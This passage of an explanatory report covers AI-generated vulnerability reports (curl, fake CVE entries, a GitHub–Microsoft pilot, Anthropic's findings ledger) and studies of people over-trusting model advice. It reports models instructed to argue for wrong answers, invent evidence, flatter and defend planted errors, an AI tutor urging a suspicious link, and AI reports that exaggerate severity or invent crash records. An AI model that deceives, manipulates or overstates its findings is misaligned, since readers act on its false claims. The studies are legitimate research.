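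Two days later the team already had five more confirmed vulnerabilities, and by 24 October it had thirteen. Stenberg decided that the project could no longer handle them all in private. Since 26 October curl has told people to post suspected flaws of LOW or MEDIUM severity on its public GitHub page, and has kept only HIGH and CRITICAL ones confidential. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains the procedure:

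1. A maintainer marks the report as awaiting assessment, and anyone can comment on it.
2. The team decides whether it is a vulnerability and how severe it is. It treats a report with no security risk, or almost none, as an ordinary bug.
3. Anyone who disagrees can present an argument, and the team will reassess the report if the argument is convincing.
4. If the team confirms a vulnerability, it merges a fix as soon as one works. It publishes the CVE entry with the next release.

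Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. He also expects better fixes. Whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, people immediately use AI to look for gaps in the fixes, and they can now do so before the release. Attackers also learn of flaws earlier, so the policy excludes serious ones. A reporter could post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, but Stenberg considers this unlikely because researchers almost never understate a problem.

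### Invented flaws in an official database

Invented reports have become rare at curl, where experts read every submission, but some have entered the public CVE records of software flaws, which nobody checks as carefully. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company JFrog found that 54 of 55 CVE entries from a single GitHub repository were fictional. The fictional entries included six supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program. Someone had posted all 55 entries within days, and one received the maximum severity score of 10.

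The entries reached the US government's official vulnerability database. Constantin says this happened because the process runs on trust. A person submits a description, the catalogue gives it a number, and the government database adds the entry, without anyone necessarily reproducing the flaw. The volume makes checking harder. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* reports 88,601 CVE entries from January to 29 October 2026, more than twice as many as in the same period of 2025.

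Fifty-four false entries are a tiny fraction of that total, but each can waste time at every company that uses the software. Constantin thinks AI agents that repair known flaws are the most likely to be fooled. An agent may accept a false entry about SQLite because it is official, and change working code to fix a flaw that never existed. False entries can also distort tests of a model. A company that takes its test cases from public records should confirm that each flaw exists, or it may count a correct verdict of "safe" as a miss.

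### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

Maintainers would have less to sort if senders checked their findings first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried this with six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

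The process had four stages, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Microsoft's security model, MAI Cyber, scanned the code. GitHub's security team then removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand whether the remaining problems were real and worked out how to fix them. The maintainers received a private report only after these steps were complete.

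| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Raw findings from the model | Thousands |
| Checked reports sent to maintainers | 99 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed by 15 November | 55 |
| Fixes included in a release by then | 14 |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about 5% of the raw findings became reports. The filter also removed duplicates of real flaws, so this share doesn't measure the model's precision. The 55 fixes suggest that maintainers accepted at least 56% of the reports. The true share could be much higher, since some fixes may take longer.

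The team's manual checks took about two days per project on average. That works out to about an hour for each report sent if one person did the checking, or almost seven hours if all seven researchers worked the full two days. Both figures include time spent on findings that the researchers rejected. An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a report before starting on a fix, so the pilot moved a considerable amount of work from the maintainers to Microsoft.

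Microsoft announced a new version of its security model alongside the results, so the company benefits if they look good. All six projects also came from a GitHub funding programme and may be better prepared than most to act on reports. Giving thousands of projects the same treatment would require far more than seven researchers.

### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic has faced that problem on a larger scale. Through Project Glasswing it gives security researchers access to its strongest models, and it also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with counts for each stage. These are the figures for 2 November:

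| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, possibly including false positives | 3,225 |
| Total reported, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. They had reviewed 17% of the candidates, up from 8% in May, so the precision across all candidates was still unknown.

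Almost two thirds of the reports went out without the firms' review. Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), so it offered maintainers a scanner whose results they sort themselves. By then, it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for everything (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). The November count of direct reports is much lower because Anthropic found that many reports duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

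VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, published a harsh review of the project. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws, using the status of each entry in Anthropic's ledger, a public list that accompanies the dashboard. The ledger had 7,349 entries:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
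| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard and found that VulnCheck had copied the numbers correctly but used the narrower count of fixes. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. VulnCheck itself found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low.

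The choice of count also affects the trend. VulnCheck objects that only 15 more flaws were marked as fixed between September and November, while the number of findings grew by almost 12,000. But the dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208 from the 421 that *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported in September. In May, Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's totals as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed. The share of reported flaws with a fix has since doubled, from 6% to 12%. That is still low, though many of the reports are recent.

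A duplicate in the ledger is a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck also misreads these duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The concern is still reasonable, because by September Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic reported them.

The review's doubts about what the 94.2% means to a maintainer are more persuasive. Anthropic's figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers won't fix, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Both take up a maintainer's time without making the software safer. Claude's severity ratings were also too high by the maintainers' standards. Of the flaws that had both ratings in the ledger in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

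Stenberg's experience shows how different the two measures can be. By early November, curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic and published 34 of them. The team decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as LOW and had yet to assess nine. Even if all nine were vulnerabilities, the confirmed share would be 15 of 34, or 44%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 94.2%, because the latter covers findings that outside firms had reviewed and counts real bugs that curl might not consider vulnerabilities. Curl is also one of the most thoroughly checked programs, so it probably has fewer easy flaws left to find.

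### Which work is scarce

Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the programming language Go, thinks these changes have ended the special status of vulnerability reports. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that maintainers used to owe the sender a quick response and public credit because the sender offered an insight few people could have had and kept it secret until a fix was ready. Language models can now find much the same flaws for anyone, including maintainers and attackers, so the insight is less rare and the secrecy less useful. The work of deciding which findings are real remains scarce, and Valsorda thinks strangers can't help with it. A maintainer who doesn't know the sender has to check the report anyway, and might as well run a model and check its output.

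Cost figures support Stenberg's view. His slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which a scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much as the scan.

A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, agrees that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck but says the hard part is fixing them. This seems to contradict Valsorda, and also Stenberg, who finds that fixes are usually quick. But seven researchers in the pilot had already done the assessment, so most of the work left for the maintainer was fixing, whereas most reports to curl never get as far as a fix.

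The pilot also shows that outsiders can take over much of the assessment if maintainers have reason to trust them. Valsorda allows for this, since his argument excludes senders whom maintainers already trust. In another example, Cornelißen's own company checked 120 findings in 15 projects and attached evidence to each before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the Linux desktop GNOME, places more value on reports from strangers. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026) argues that most AI-written reports are now good, although they are too long, often exaggerate the severity and sometimes still contain invented crash records. He wants GNOME projects to stop banning them, because almost all vulnerability reports now come from AI and a ban would also block reports of real flaws. He also opposes making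 senders rewrite reports in their own words, because someone who finds 100 flaws would need months to do it and might give up or publish the flaws elsewhere. Curl's policy, by contrast, asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own voice, since a maintainer can need an hour to read a long explanation that a model wrote in seconds.

Valsorda's claim about confidentiality is harder to accept for serious flaws. Finding one may still take a strong model, a large budget or luck, but an attacker who reads a public report needs none of these. Stenberg withheld all details of curl's high-severity flaw until the fix was ready.

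## How readers respond to confident errors

A maintainer who reads a model's security report has to accept or reject it, and either decision can be wrong. Over-trust is accepting a wrong output, as when an engineer believes the report of SQL injection in the safe Flask function and rewrites the query. Under-trust is rejecting a correct one, such as a similar report about a function that really is unsafe.

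| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | Right decision | Under-trust |
| Output is wrong | Over-trust | Right decision |

An experiment on readers needs both correct and wrong outputs, just as a trial of a model needs both safe and flawed code. If all the outputs were wrong, a warning that made people reject more outputs of every kind would seem to improve their judgement, although it had only made them more suspicious.

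### Adopting a model's suggestions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people and a model could do better together than the model alone. They used 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested specialist knowledge, factual recall or the reading of long documents. Others required judging from a record of an AI assistant's work whether it had behaved suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. About 420 people recruited online also answered the questions. They could use the internet and other AI tools, but were not supposed to rely on AI alone.

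On the 952 questions in the main test, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of combining them, which used the participants' answer on some questions where the model was unsure, reached 69.3%. The study was far too small to detect this 0.4-point gain reliably. The potential gain was small in any case, because the participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

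The researchers then tried two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. One group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Another group of 59 got each question split into subtasks. The model answered the subtasks it was confident about, participants answered the rest, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. The table shows the share of right answers on the 122 questions in the final comparison.

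| | Model's own answer was right (46 questions) | Model's own answer was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The model's suggestions raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 29.0) on questions the model had got right. The gain of 5.3 points on the other questions could be due to chance. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance.

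Fewer than 61% of participants accepted a wrong answer. The model counted as wrong when its most common answer was wrong, but one of the two suggestions could still be right. In these cases, 22% of the participants who adopted a suggestion gave the right answer, so about 48% of all participants adopted a wrong one (0.61 × 0.78). Those who rejected both suggestions were right only 28.9% of the time. Participants also did no worse with the suggestions than without them, even when the model was wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones than that the suggestions did harm.

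A reader with this difficulty is poor at filtering out errors. Suppose an engineer receives 100 vulnerability reports, half of them correct, and accepts them at the same rates as these participants. On average, the engineer accepts 38.5 correct reports and 30.5 wrong ones, so 56% of the accepted reports are correct, compared with 50% of those received.

The subtasks didn't produce the same asymmetry, but they didn't significantly improve accuracy on either group of questions. They helped when a question required several separate facts, which people could look up one by one. They failed on every question about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a suspicious link. The model split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, the subject of the lesson, and none involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

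Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks avoided over-reliance because participants did not see the model's answers. But they also describe a screen that showed the model's proposed answer next to each subtask, so the experiment can't show whether hiding a model's answers prevents over-reliance.

Participants also under-trusted the model. On 20 questions, most of them did not choose a correct suggestion. But on 15 others, two wrong suggestions led most of them away from the right answer, which most people without help had found. Participants tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right. The suggestions helped most when they were quick to check, for example when they pointed to the relevant part of a long story. A vulnerability report that names the exact line is similarly quick to check.

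### After people have seen errors

People might become more careful once they have seen a tool fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool drawing ten diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The researchers drew a price at random, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

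| Failures seen | Mean bid | Average winnings if the tool kept failing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 of 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 of 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants who saw more failures bid less, as the researchers expected, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the average winnings fell by 20 cents. The low bids after a single failure look like under-trust, though participants may also have bid low because they disliked gambling or doubted their skill at writing the descriptions, which they had to do themselves. Those reasons only partly explain why the bids changed so little.

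Which diagrams the tool failed on made no clear difference to participants' bids. The mean bid was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This conflicts with the finding by Dreyfuss and Raux, described earlier, that a failure on an easy task counts heavily against a model. In a questionnaire, failures on simple diagrams did lower participants' expectations of AI slightly more than failures on complex ones, so failures may affect opinions and bids differently.

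Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people a much stronger reason for distrust. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser by text message. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and let it invent evidence.

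In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the student's own answer, whether or not that answer was right.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
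| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Most students followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row, even though they had noticed its errors. They rated how often it was wrong at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. About 40% would have switched answers on the fifth question by chance, because it was one the student had been unsure about.

When the adviser that had always been right argued for a false answer, 96% of the students accepted it. The same could happen with a model whose reports are usually correct, because an engineer who reads one of its occasional errors has good reason to expect another correct report.

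### Tone, length and signs of over-trust

The students were no better at recognising true claims than false ones. In the fifth conversation, the adviser persuaded 76% of them when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. In later experiments, talking with the model persuaded people more than just reading its answer. People also followed model advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Because the models were instructed to persuade, people may be less likely to accept a model's ordinary mistakes.

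Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work suggesting that users also mistake fluency and length for accuracy (*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people accept more wrong advice, but says that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

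Liu and colleagues looked for signs of over-trust in the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 participants who worked with GPT-4, an older model. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers gave the model plausible errors for each task and told it to defend them. For the summary and the trip, they measured over-trust as the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared each participant's score with and without the model.

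Software then grouped short stretches of activity, and the researchers examined the groups linked to high or low over-trust:

| High over-trust | Low over-trust |
|---|---|
| Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute and edited the text |
| Went back to the model's answer for each item in the ranking | Read the answer, then ranked the items independently |
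| Moved quickly to prominent parts of the page and pasted long passages | Went to specific places and changed the wording |

Participants who read the task carefully before starting also kept fewer errors. Several who kept many errors had hesitated and questioned the model, but then accepted its answer. Questioning the model helped little because it had instructions to justify its mistakes. An engineer who doubts a vulnerability report would do better to check the code than to ask the model whether it is sure.

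These behaviours are only correlated with over-trust. Someone in a hurry might both paste more and check less, so a ban on pasting might not help. The measure for the summary and the trip also doesn't capture under-trust, because a participant who discarded everything the model wrote would have kept no planted errors.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Students and people recruited online may have little experience with the tasks they are given. Experts can compare a model's answer with what they already know. The best evidence on how experts respond comes from medicine.

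*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, an older study by Dratsch and colleagues that did not involve a language model. Twenty-seven radiologists examined 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
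|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the harm but didn't prevent it. More than half of the very experienced group's ratings were wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

An early trial with a language model is often cited as evidence of the opposite problem, that readers reject correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave one group of physicians a model alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, these physicians had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the group without the model. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The physicians who had the model may have rejected its good advice or prompted it poorly.

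Wrong advice can still mislead physicians trained in AI. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with this training could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Those whose recommendations contained errors in half the cases scored 73.3%, and those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound recommendations, the errors lowered scores on the other cases by about 23 points. Everyone had access to advice, so the trial doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none.

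In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the answer and cited sources given by CORA, an assistant built on the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout. After judging whether the sources supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

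The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No comparison group simply reconsidered the questions, so part of the gain may have come from thinking about them a second time. The next table covers the cases where CORA's advice could have made a difference.

| | CORA right, physician wrong at first | CORA wrong, physician right at first |
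|---|---|---|
| Cases | 171 | 48 |
| Physician's final answer right | 110 (64.3%) | 31 (64.6%) |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 61 | 17 |

The physicians handled right and wrong advice about equally well, but they lost 61 answers to under-trust and only 17 to over-trust because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. The published counts imply that CORA alone answered about 87.5% of the questions correctly, so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. If the tool had usually been wrong, the same habits would have led mostly to over-trust.

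The physicians relied heavily on the citations. When they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice in 76.9% of cases, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. But they resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported it, compared with 23 of 25 when they did not. These groups are small, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. A vulnerability report that cites a real CVE or a page of documentation could have the same effect, even if the source concerns a different version of the code.

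Studies disagree on whether explanations help readers catch a model's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians find and correct a model's errors. The type of explanation may account for the difference, because a reader can check written reasoning step by step.

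Physicians may also behave differently in a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real practice. Researchers trained software to identify which notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help, and it did little better than chance. The physicians had apparently not copied the model's assessments wholesale. However, the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

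### Developers who misjudged their speed

People can also be wrong about how much a model helps them. METR (2026), a non-profit research organisation, has run two experiments on this with software developers. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. According to Fortune, the developers had expected AI to make them faster. On average, they thought it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

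METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where it saved the most time. Others found it hard to record their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but can't say by how much.

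The 2025 slowdown is therefore not a good estimate for current tools. The gap between perceived and measured time may outlast the slowdown, because developers can't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. A security team that wants to know whether a model saves time should record the hours spent on comparable tasks with and without it, including time spent checking false alarms, which is easy to forget.

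### Comparing remedies

Four of the remedies that researchers have tested have a measured comparison:

| Remedy | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people after each decision whether the model was right | No feedback | People followed an adviser with a record of wrong answers 21% of the time, down from 48% |
| Rating each answer with other models and stating the model's general accuracy | The answer alone | Diagnostic scores rose by 7.6 points |
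| Asking about the assumptions behind an answer | No questions | No significant difference in over-trust |
| Splitting the work into subtasks | No help | No significant difference in accuracy |

Jones and colleagues found that people followed an adviser with a good record 67% of the time when they had feedback, but only 38% of the time without it. Without feedback, they followed that adviser less often than the one that had always been wrong. Apparently, they couldn't judge the advisers' reliability from the conversations alone. Feedback taught them which adviser to trust but didn't help them judge its individual answers, so it didn't protect the students who accepted a false answer from an adviser with a perfect record.

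*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the ratings, in which 72 physicians assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average from three models of different families.

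The confidence interval for the gain runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the effect could be very small. The group received the general accuracy figure and the ratings together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The ratings may also work less well on natural errors. The researchers had planted the mistakes, so the other three models were unlikely to make the same ones. Different models often make the same natural errors, as the alarm-filtering experiment showed, and a shared error could get a green light.

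Uncertainty shown to readers is useful only if it reflects the real chance of an error, and models' own confidence often does not. The ratings in this trial had an advantage because they came from a source other than the model that gave the advice.

Asking readers about assumptions is meant to make them think, rather than give them more information. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review five drafts by GPT-4o, three of which contained a planted error. Each draft came with the plan the model had followed. Before deciding, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another considered what would happen if an important step changed. The remaining participants answered both kinds of question or neither.

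Over-trust was lowest among people who examined assumptions and highest among those who considered changes to the plan. The difference was significant but small, with a Cramér's V of 0.19 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Neither group differed significantly from people who received no questions. The claim in the paper's abstract that questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing over-trust is therefore too strong.

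A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, appears to show the opposite. Its odds ratio of 0.45 implies that examining assumptions cut the odds of a correct judgement by more than half, compared with receiving no questions. The unadjusted results rank all four groups in the reverse order, yet the researchers call the two rankings consistent. They may have swapped the codes for right and wrong judgements in the adjusted analysis. If so, the questions more than halved the odds of an error and are worth testing again.

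Answering before seeing the model's answer gives readers something to compare it with, but doesn't reliably prevent over-trust. The dermatologists and the psychology students all answered before they saw any advice. *AI Consilium* summarises a more direct test, a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. Diagnosis improved over conventional resources whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, so the order may not matter much.

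A general warning is easy to give, but there is little sign that it is enough. Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might be wrong and to think critically. Without feedback, students still followed the adviser with a record of wrong answers almost half the time. Every student received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

None of these experiments used vulnerability reports. Engineers get some feedback on the job, but they are much more likely to find out that they accepted a false report than that they rejected a correct one. A company could correct this by mixing cases with known answers into the reports its engineers review, and revealing each answer right after the engineer decides.

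The company should also break the results down by type of flaw. An engineer who knew only Codex's overall record on the Java projects could easily trust it too much when it reported no command injections, a type of flaw it mostly missed.
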